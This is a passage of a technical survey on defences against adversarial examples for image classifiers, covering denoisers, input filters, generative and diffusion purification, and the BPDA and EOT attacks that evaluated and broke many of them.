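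*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested MagNet on adversarial examples made by attacking an undefended classifier. The attack adds an $L_1$ penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective, which cancels small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the perturbation on the others. About 90% of these examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the original Carlini–Wagner attack. The successful examples had larger Euclidean distortions, averaging about 2.8 against 1.5 on MNIST, but size alone does not explain the difference there. Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack also produces larger changes, yet it did not improve the attack because MagNet's detectors caught more of the images. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's best published results with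 the copy they trained, so the original may have been somewhat stronger.

The guided denoiser had a better record against attackers of this kind, having won a competition full of them. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, looked into why. They found that defended models base their decisions on different regions of the image from ordinary networks, so a perturbation tuned to an ordinary network's gradient often misses. Their remedy was to find one perturbation that works on many copies of the image, each shifted by up to 10 pixels. If the gradient hardly changes under such small shifts, this amounts to blurring it with a fixed kernel $W$:

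$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

"Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks" describes an attack that blurs the gradient used to craft an adversarial image, which adds almost nothing to the running time. Without access to the defences, the paper's best attack fooled eight of them, including the guided denoiser, 82% of the time on average. Three of the paper's four researchers had helped to create that denoiser.

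Researchers still propose new denoisers. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses one to protect object detectors, and acknowledges that standard denoisers suffer from error amplification.

### How much of the perturbation a denoiser must remove

Even against an attacker who is unaware of it, a denoiser has to be very accurate. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) simulated a defender who knew the exact perturbation, as no real defender would, and removed a random share of it without altering the underlying image. They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with an undefended ResNet-152 whose accuracy on clean images was 79%. Against FGSM at 8/255, removing half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and removing 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

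The linear argument predicts nearly this result. To first order, the rise in loss is proportional to the amount of perturbation that remains, so a fifth of an 8/255 attack should do about as much damage as a complete attack at 1.6/255. In a separate test on 1,000 images, complete FGSM attacks left the undefended network with 16.4% accuracy at 1/255 and 11% at 2/255. A denoiser that removes four-fifths of a perturbation therefore helps little if the classifier already fails against one a fifth of the size. (Partial removal worked better against PGD, which Niu and colleagues attribute to its smaller distortions.)

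Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency and three high-frequency bands. On ImageNet at 8/255, accuracy was 2% after they removed the low band and 0% after they removed any single high band. It reached 70% only when they removed the low band and two of the high bands together. These results suggest that adversarial noise is harder to filter out than Gu and Rigazio's blurring tests had led them to guess, since they had supposed it was mostly high-frequency. Erasing three-quarters of the perturbation in an autoencoder's internal representation also left accuracy under PGD at only about 48%.

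Niu and colleagues responded with a denoiser that compresses every frequency band, and reported 53.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, against 44.8% for an adversarially trained network. The comparison is doubtful because the adversarially trained network lost only 0.6 points from its clean accuracy, which suggests that the PGD examples were made against the undefended classifier. They also ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, but at 4/255 accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as the 59.0% in the first test. An attack that uses the defence's own gradients should do far more damage. This one may have been weak because the design uses a tanh function to push most of the compressed high-frequency features close to −1 or 1, where the function is nearly flat, so very little gradient gets back to the input. If so, the denoiser's real robustness is probably much lower than reported.

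## Image compression, random changes and other hand-made filters

Learned denoisers failed because an attacker can differentiate through them as easily as through the classifier. Several teams therefore tried filters that have no useful derivative or that change the image differently on every run. Most of these filters come from ordinary image processing and need no adversarial examples for training. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, said most explicitly that a strong filter should be both non-differentiable and random. They considered median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, a weak defence because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

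### What the filters remove

Guo and colleagues tested five filters on ImageNet. The simplest, bit-depth reduction, rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. A small change disappears if the pixel still rounds to the same level. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding removes faint detail, which may include part of a perturbation but also includes some of the real image. It blocks the gradient in the same way as bit-depth reduction. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, point out that JPEG uses the same rounding tables whatever the image contains, and they cite an earlier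 measurement of an 8% loss of accuracy on clean images.

Random cropping keeps the perturbation but changes its position and scale. The defender takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image 224 pixels wide, enlarges them to full size and averages the network's predictions. Cropping is differentiable, so only the randomness hinders the attacker.

Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds the simplest image that agrees with them:

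$$\min_z\;\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the values the defence keeps and 0 for the rest, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting image keeps broad shapes but loses fine texture and much of the perturbation. An attacker would have to differentiate through the solution of an optimisation problem that changes on every run.

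Image quilting discards the attacker's pixels and rebuilds the image from 5-by-5 patches taken from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. For each position it finds the ten closest patches, picks one at random, and joins neighbouring patches along the least visible seam. The attacker can still influence which patches are closest, but that choice is discrete and has no derivative.

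In their hardest test, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on filtered images and gave the attacker access to the classifiers but not the filter. The attacks changed each image by 6% of its Euclidean length. Under DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, accuracy was 44.9% with cropping, 44.7% with total variance minimisation and 34.5% with quilting. Ensemble adversarial training reached 1.8%, though it did best against FGSM, an attack used in its training. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction were weak defences.

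The comparison favours the filters, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not know about the filter. They had themselves criticised other defences for breaking Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They also considered it a disadvantage that an adversarially trained network remains differentiable. In hindsight this was an advantage, because it let other researchers check the claimed robustness with ordinary attacks.

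### BPDA: a substitute for the missing derivative

A filter that rounds pixel values to eight evenly spaced levels changes 0.43 to 3/7, or about 0.429, because $0.43\times7=3.01$ rounds to 3. Every input between 0.357 and 0.5 gives the same output, so the derivative there is zero. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by that zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

BPDA gets round this by treating the two passes differently. On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real filter and feeds 3/7 to the classifier. Suppose the classifier's gradient at that value is +2, which means that the loss rises as the filtered pixel gets brighter. On the backward pass, the attacker pretends that the filter returned its input unchanged. The derivative of that identity function is 1, so the estimated slope for the original pixel is also +2. For a filter $g$ whose output resembles its input,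 the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

The attacker now knows to brighten the pixel. Adding the full budget of 0.031 brings it to 0.461, which still rounds to 3/7, so the filter removes the change. But a pixel at 0.48 reaches 0.511 and rounds to 4/7, so the output jumps by 0.143, more than four times the budget. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% of them cross a threshold in the direction the attacker wants, and 22% of 0.143 is 0.031. Rounding thus erases most of the small changes but magnifies the others, and on average the filtered image moves as far as the unfiltered one. The identity function is therefore a good approximation of the filter across thousands of pixels, even though it is poor at any single pixel.

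The substitute can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another defence from the same period, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, on the backward pass only. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, this attack reduced accuracy without adversarial training to 0%, whereas the defence's designers had measured 50%. Using the ramp on both passes made the attack many times less effective, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different network from the one under attack. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because every gradient is slightly wrong.

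A recent test of JPEG shows how much the choice of substitute can matter. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put JPEG in front of an ImageNet classifier, which then had 70.3% accuracy on clean images. At 8/255, an attacker who ignored the compression left accuracy at 60.8%. Ten steps of BPDA with the identity as the substitute reduced it to 10.0%, and a hundred steps using a U-net trained to imitate JPEG for the backward pass reduced it to 0.2%.

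### EOT: an average over random draws

Random filters hinder attackers differently, because an attacker can compute a gradient for one random draw, but the defence will make another when it classifies the image. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) relied only on this randomness. They enlarged each 299-pixel ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The method needs no retraining, and it reduced accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points on images that the networks had classified correctly without it.

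Their strongest attack looked for a perturbation that fooled 21 fixed versions at once. Against the Inception-v3 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on nearly all 21 versions, but accuracy on fresh random versions was still 62.9%. FGSM reduced it to 32.8% with a single step of 10/255. A one-step attack usually beats an iterative one only when something has gone wrong with the iterative one, which here had fitted the 21 versions too closely. The Carlini–Wagner attack also stops at about the smallest change that works, so a slight shift can undo it, whereas FGSM always uses the largest change allowed. In a smaller experiment with four possible positions, accuracy was still 70.2% in the fourth position on Carlini–Wagner examples that fooled the network in the other three.

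EOT removes the fixed set. Write $t$ for one random draw of the filter. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all draws, and the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\,L\big(f(t(x)),y\big)=\mathbb{E}_t\,\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)),y\big)\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big).$$

At every step, the attacker makes $k$ new random draws, computes a gradient for each and moves along the mean gradient. Suppose that the gradient at some pixel averages 0.01 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, while the mean of 40 draws gives the right sign about 90% of the time. The same averaging works when the randomness lies inside the network, as in stochastic activation pruning.

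With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy under random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) used for the original figure. They could also make the classifier output any label they chose. To rule out lucky random draws, they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

They broke all five of Guo and colleagues' filters with the same two tools: EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both together for total variance minimisation and quilting. The best filters had kept more than 60% accuracy when the perturbation was 1% of the image's Euclidean length, the smallest budget in the original tests. At that budget accuracy fell to 0%, again with any label the attackers chose. (Athalye and colleagues also give this budget as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, 0.005 in one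 place and 0.05 in another. Only 0.005 can be right, because pixel values never exceed 1.)

### Hidden randomness and the cost of attack

Both defence teams had explained in advance why such attacks should fail. Guo and colleagues argued that an attacker would need one perturbation that works on the whole range of filtered images, which is harder than fooling a single image. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all 12,528 versions together was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

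Fooling many versions is harder than fooling one, but the attacker does not have to know the defender's draw or try every possible draw. EOT estimates an average from a sample of draws, and its precision depends on the size of that sample and hardly at all on the number of possible draws. Using forty draws makes each step take about forty times as much computation, which slows a determined attacker but does not stop them.

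The defender is also limited in how much randomness they can add, because the classifier has to recognise a clean image under nearly every random draw. The filtered versions must therefore share many of the features the network uses. That probably helps the attacker too, since a perturbation that exploits those shared features will work on most of the versions.

Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be a stronger defence if the attacker does not know exactly how it works. This is plausible, but the patches used for quilting came from ImageNet's public training set, so an attacker could build a similar database, much as Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders to attack MagNet.

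The best real-world evidence for random resizing comes from the NIPS 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues' entry, which Kurakin and colleagues list in second place, added the filter to a network trained with ensemble adversarial training. It scored 0.924, while the same kind of network without the filter scored 0.773 and came 56th. The filter clearly helped, but it faced only attacks that were not designed to defeat it, as did the guided denoiser that won.

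### Pixel deflection

Prakash and colleagues made their filter, pixel deflection, non-differentiable because attackers could differentiate through smooth filters. The method replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another random pixel from a small square around it, and repeats this many times. It replaces background pixels more often, because attacks spread their changes over the whole image while classifiers rely mainly on the object. The defence locates the object using a map of the regions that contribute to the network's five most likely labels, since the top label may already be wrong.

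Changing 1% of the pixels did not alter the label of a clean image, but the experiments changed only 0.1%, or about 90 pixels in a 299 × 299 image. Deflection alone therefore leaves almost all of the perturbation in place. The second stage, wavelet denoising, acts on the whole image. It splits the image into patterns of different sizes and positions, shrinks the weak ones towards zero and recombines them all.

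Prakash and colleagues did not test their defence against PGD because, they said, it does not scale well to large images. Athalye and Carlini attacked the defence with PGD, using BPDA to handle the pixel replacement. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It also produced a label chosen in advance in 97% of cases, where success required that label to appear in at least nine out of ten runs.

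### ME-Net and matrix reconstruction

By 2019, defenders knew about BPDA and tested against it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, proposed a filter that deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, a technique familiar from recommendation systems, where it predicts the ratings that users have not given. The method treats the image as a table of numbers. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values measure how strong the patterns are. In most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns account for 90% of the image's energy, the sum of its squared values. ME-Net looks for a table $\hat M$ that fits the surviving pixels $X_{ij}$ and needs few patterns. One version minimises

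$$\frac12\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{kept}}\big(\hat M_{ij}-X_{ij}\big)^2+\lambda\,\|\hat M\|_* ,$$

where $\|\hat M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The hope is that an object's overall shape survives this process and a finely tuned perturbation does not. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on ten reconstructions of every image, each with a different random mask.

ME-Net's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 looked strong. Under 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA, it kept 40.8% accuracy without adversarial training. With adversarial training it kept 52.8%, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone on the same architecture. Yang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks, one that attacked the reconstructed image and one that restricted the perturbation to the image's strongest patterns. Without adversarial training, these left accuracy at 41.5% and 64.9%. Neither did better than the plain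 BPDA attack, which should have been a warning that they were the wrong attacks.

ME-Net was one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks. The researchers noticed that earlier tests had not averaged over the random masks. Yang and colleagues had restarted their attack several times, but restarts do not help if every step follows a noisy gradient. The researchers mainly attacked a faster version of the filter, which drops the small singular values. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, or to 50% with adversarial training. When they averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The attack also reduced the accuracy of the slower version, given by the formula above, to 13% without adversarial training.

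The 32% is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without ME-Net, which was above 40% for the same architecture. The filter had made a robust network worse, probably because it weakened the attack used to generate the training examples. The remaining 15% is explained by training on masked and rebuilt images, which had given the network a little robustness. When the researchers removed the filter and attacked the classifier alone, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. Yang and colleagues' intuition was therefore partly right, though more about the training than the filter.

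### Feature squeezing and combined defences

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, combines bit-depth reduction with median smoothing in the hope that filters that are weak alone will be strong together. Bit-depth reduction is meant to erase small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing is meant to erase large changes to a few. The paper uses the filters mainly to detect adversarial images. The system classifies the original image and its squeezed versions, then rejects the image if the predicted probabilities for any two versions differ too much. Against attacks that ignored the defence, the detector was right 99.74% of the time on a mix of clean and adversarial images.

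He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the filters separately and then together, using about 100 images from each dataset. BPDA did not exist yet, so to get past bit-depth reduction they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the network without the filter, put every intermediate image through the real filter, and kept the closest one that still fooled the network. They used random restarts to search more paths. They found adversarial examples for every image, and the table gives the average Euclidean distance they needed.

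| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination was 23% harder to beat than bit-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it seemed easier to beat. This seems odd, because an image that passes the detector with a wrong label will nearly always fool the network after bit-depth reduction too. The 0.945 figure is probably too high because the first attack was far from optimal. Even so, the results don't suggest that the two filters together make a strong defence. The successful CIFAR-10 examples also had a lower average suspicion score from the detector than clean images, 0.168 against 0.225.

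He and colleagues then combined three detectors by other researchers that had not been designed to work together. The distance needed to fool them on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, a change still too small to see. This is partly because adversarial examples transfer between detectors, as they do between classifiers. In one pairing, examples made to fool one detector also fooled the other 96% of the time, although in other pairings the rate was as low as 18%. They concluded that an ensemble of weak defences is not a strong one.

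Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the joint detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using existing attacks at stronger settings. The changes to the images were still hard to notice.

### Compression with realistic reconstructions

Räber and colleagues returned to compression in 2025 with neural codecs, networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. Unlike JPEG, some of these codecs invent plausible detail to replace what compression removed. A codec might lose the exact pattern of the leaves on a tree and draw other leaves in their place. Training balances three goals:

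$$\text{rate}+\lambda\cdot\text{distortion}-\beta\cdot\text{realism}.$$

The rate is the size of the compressed file. Distortion measures how far a rebuilt image is from its original, while realism measures how closely rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. Räber and colleagues hypothesised that realism makes a codec hard to attack, because it keeps images within the range of images the classifier was trained on and covers the perturbation with new detail. One codec, CRDR, has a setting for $\beta$, so they could vary realism within a single network.

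They attacked the codecs with PGD using the true gradients, two forms of BPDA, an attack designed to make the codec distort the image, and gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting. High realism helped in every comparison. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the strongest attack on CRDR left 34.5% accuracy with high realism and 16.3% with low realism. They concluded that gradient masking did not explain the difference.

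Most of these attacks used only ten steps, however. In a separate test on 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues ran PGD for longer:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 2/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 38.1% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 37.1% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 36.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
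| 400 | 7.7% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Stopping the attack too early accounted for nearly half of the ten-step accuracy at 4/255 and nearly three-quarters at 8/255. The realistic codec was still more accurate than the other under the longer attack, partly because it was more accurate on clean images (62.0% against 46.1%). But it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy at 4/255 (31% against 17%). Accuracy at 2/255 stopped falling after about 100 steps, as expected if some of the robustness is real, though PGD can also level off because it is stuck.

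The evidence against gradient masking is less convincing. Räber and colleagues measured how irregular the loss is around an image and found about the same irregularity at both realism settings, so realism does not seem to add any masking. But both values were about six times that of the classifier alone, which suggests that the codec itself causes some masking. They also argue that a defence that fails at large attack budgets is probably not masking its gradients at small ones. That rules out gradients with no information, but not poor gradients. At 8/255, the attack on the high-realism codec worked slightly better with gradients from a lower realism setting, although a substitute should not work better than the true gradient. They did not run a gradient-free search against the defence, which would have been a useful check.

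Two of their other results show how misleading a codec's gradients can be. An older neural codec without realism kept 78.9% accuracy at 4/255 under 400 steps of PGD, and replacing part of its gradient with random numbers made no difference. Accuracy was 1.0% when the attacker used the U-net substitute's gradient instead. They also re-examined their earlier claim that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds and 7.1% when it differentiated through only one.

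Unlike the earlier filters, the realistic codec has not been reduced to zero accuracy at 4/255 by any published attack in this literature. However, its 19% accuracy is only an upper bound and has had little outside scrutiny. It is also low by current standards. Räber and colleagues tested eleven of the most robust ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which had between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Putting CRDR in front of these models lowered the accuracy of all eleven, on clean images and at every budget tested.

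## Rebuilding the input with a generative model

Image filters remove detail by fixed rules. A generative model is a network that learns from examples which images are likely, and it can usually produce new ones. From 2017, several teams used such models to replace a suspicious input with a similar but more likely image before classifying it, a procedure now called purification. The autoencoders of Gu and Rigazio and of MagNet had a similar aim, but most of the newer defences run a long search or a long chain of small steps instead of a single pass through a network, which makes their gradients much harder to compute.

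### Adversarial examples as unlikely images

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that adversarial examples lie very close to clean images but mostly in regions where the training distribution has low probability. Almost no training images fall in these regions, so a classifier could be expected to make mistakes there. If this is right, moving the input to a nearby point with higher probability should remove the perturbation, whichever attack produced it.

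They tested the idea with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The probability of a whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A PixelCNN trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images assigns each new image a probability, which is then ranked against those of the training images. An image less likely than 99% of the training images gets a p-value of about 0.01. Adversarial images from four attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255 were systematically less likely than clean test images, although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

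Two of the paper's own observations weaken the hypothesis as an explanation of why classifiers fail. Random noise of the same size also made images unlikely, but an undefended network still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, against 0% under the strongest attack. Low probability alone therefore does not cause the mistakes. PixelCNN also detected changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it. The attacks tested did nothing to keep the probability high, so the result applies only to the examples they found, and there may be other adversarial examples nearby that the model rates as likely.

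### PixelDefend

The defence looks for the likeliest image within a fixed distance of the input:

$$\max_{x^*}\;p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to 16/255, twice the usual attack budget. Nobody can find the likeliest image within this range exactly, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less likely. PixelDefend therefore works greedily. It goes through the image row by row, and for each pixel value PixelCNN gives the probability of all 256 possible values, given the pixels already cleaned. PixelDefend picks the likeliest value within 16 steps of the original. If the original value is 120, for example, it picks from 104 to 136. If 131 has the highest probability in that range, the value becomes 131, and PixelCNN uses it in the next prediction. Because PixelDefend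 chooses one value at a time, the finished image need not be the likeliest overall.

At an attack budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network with PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack, while its clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained on FGSM examples gave about 70% accuracy under attack, compared with 32% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. The attacks used the classifier's weights but did not account for the purifier. The guided denoiser had looked strong because its tests had the same omission.

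Song and colleagues considered an attack on the whole system and gave reasons to think it would be hard. They unrolled the purifier into one very deep differentiable network and ran an early form of PGD on it. The gradients vanished, and after about 10 hours of computation the 100 "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They also argued that PixelCNN and the classifier have separate weights, so a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. That argument has some force, but the experiment did not test it because the attack left the images unchanged.

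Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute, which is reasonable because the purified image never differs from the input by more than 16/255 at any pixel. The attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9% with perturbations of up to 0.031. They had to run the real purifier on the forward pass, because the attack failed completely when they used the identity on both passes. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network and found no gain in robustness over that network alone.

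### Defense-GAN

PixelDefend adjusts the pixels of the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, discarded them and built a new image. They first trained a generative adversarial network on clean images. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and all the images it can produce form a thin surface in the space of possible images. To classify $x$, the defence looks for the closest point on that surface,

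$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points. Too many steps are harmful, because the search then begins to reproduce the perturbation as well.

On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers against FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN, and never exceeded 33.1% without it. The attacks targeted the defence as well as the classifier, and the researchers attributed the attacks' failure to the search loop, since an attacker has to propagate the gradient back through every step. As evidence, they reported that one classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 98.8% with 200 search steps but 94.7% with 25.

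A long loop can make the gradient vanish without making the classifier any safer. If each step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, 200 steps shrink it by a factor of more than a billion. The paper's results show a strong sign of this gradient masking, because attackers who knew less did more damage. On the same classifier, FGSM examples transferred from substitute models, with the same budget of 0.3, reduced accuracy to 93.1% and 91.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 87.9% under the white-box attack and only 58.6% and 47.9% under the transferred ones.

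### Changing variables to avoid the search

Athalye and colleagues got round the loop by searching among images that the defence should leave alone. Suppose a purifier $g$ moves every image to the nearest point on some surface. An image already on the surface should come back unchanged. If an attacker has a differentiable function $h$ that produces only such images, then

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for every } z,$$

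and attacking $f(g(x))$ reduces to attacking $f(h(z))$, which involves no search loop. Defense-GAN provides a suitable $h$, namely its own generator. The attacker minimises

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small once the classifier gets the image wrong. Each step differentiates through the generator only once, so the gradients neither vanish nor explode.

The attack found an adversarial example for every MNIST image, with an average Euclidean distortion of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. All of these examples were outputs of a generator trained only on clean digits. This undermines the principle behind the defence, because even a perfect search for the nearest generated image would return them unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues, who concurrently developed nearly the same defence, found the same weakness and added adversarial training to counter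 it.

The examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and replaces even a generated image with a different one. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked it with BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images and left 55% accuracy. The successful attacks had a distortion of up to about 4.0, which is large for a digit. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy thus came from a flaw in its search, and a better search would have made it easier to attack with the generator's own images.

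### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier and called the defence DiffPure. It begins by adding Gaussian noise to the input:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is a random draw with independent standard normal entries, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the result contains less of the original image and more noise. A model that generates images from scratch typically starts at $t=1000$, where almost no image is left. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at $t=100$ so that the object remains recognisable.

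The model then works backwards from $t=100$ to 0. At each step a network $n$ estimates the noise in the current image, and the model removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z_t$:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,n(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure needs no adversarial examples and no retraining of the classifier, but Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it is too slow for real-time use.

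The defence is meant to work because noise makes a clean image and its adversarial version harder to tell apart, so the reverse process should treat them almost alike. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain that the amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, report results for DiffPure on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255. With $t$ as a fraction of the full process, accuracy under attack was 40.63% at $t = 0.2$, 48.24% at 0.3 and 41.67% at 0.4. Clean accuracy fell from 73.96% to 61.71% over the same range.

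Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, point out that this does not guarantee that the purified image keeps its original class, so a noisy image of a cat may become a realistic image of a dog.

The distributions of noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images may also remain well apart at the noise level DiffPure uses. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at $t=100$ has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, more than five times the budget of 8/255. But an attack makes coordinated changes to 3,072 values, and their combined Euclidean length is typically about 1.08, or more than six standard deviations. Someone who had both the clean and adversarial images could tell which one a noisy version came from with an error rate below one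 in a thousand. To address this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, trained the reverse process to lead from noisy adversarial images back to clean ones. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 percentage points on average.

### DiffPure's score under better attacks

To compute DiffPure's exact gradient, an attacker must backpropagate through 100 evaluations of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. The random draws also make every gradient noisy. *DiffAttack* (2023), which introduces an attack designed for such defences, attributes the failure of earlier general-purpose attacks to memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

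Li and colleagues trace the consequences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack on DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 90.49% | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | 90.43% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues, 200 steps, 40 draws per step | 90.49% | 45.64% |
| Li and colleagues, 400 steps, 20 draws per step | 90.49% | 46.16% |

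Nie and colleagues obtained 71.29% with AutoAttack. To save memory, they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards instead of storing the whole chain. Lee and Kim used PGD with EOT. In the version that Pei and colleagues follow, the attack takes 200 steps with 20 random draws at each, and computes gradients through a surrogate, a shortened version of the reverse process. Li and colleagues used the same numbers of steps and draws but differentiated through the full process, storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest on the backward pass. One adversarial image takes 400,000 forward evaluations of the diffusion network, not counting the backward passes. Doubling the draws or the steps made no difference, which suggests that this kind of attack was close to its limit.

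The classifier behind the purifier also affects the result. Lee and Kim's 51.13% is for the very large WideResNet-70-16, and their attack left 46.84% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. (Pei and colleagues report 56.84% for the smaller network, but two other papers give 46.84%, so this is probably an error.) Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little unless the papers use the same classifier.

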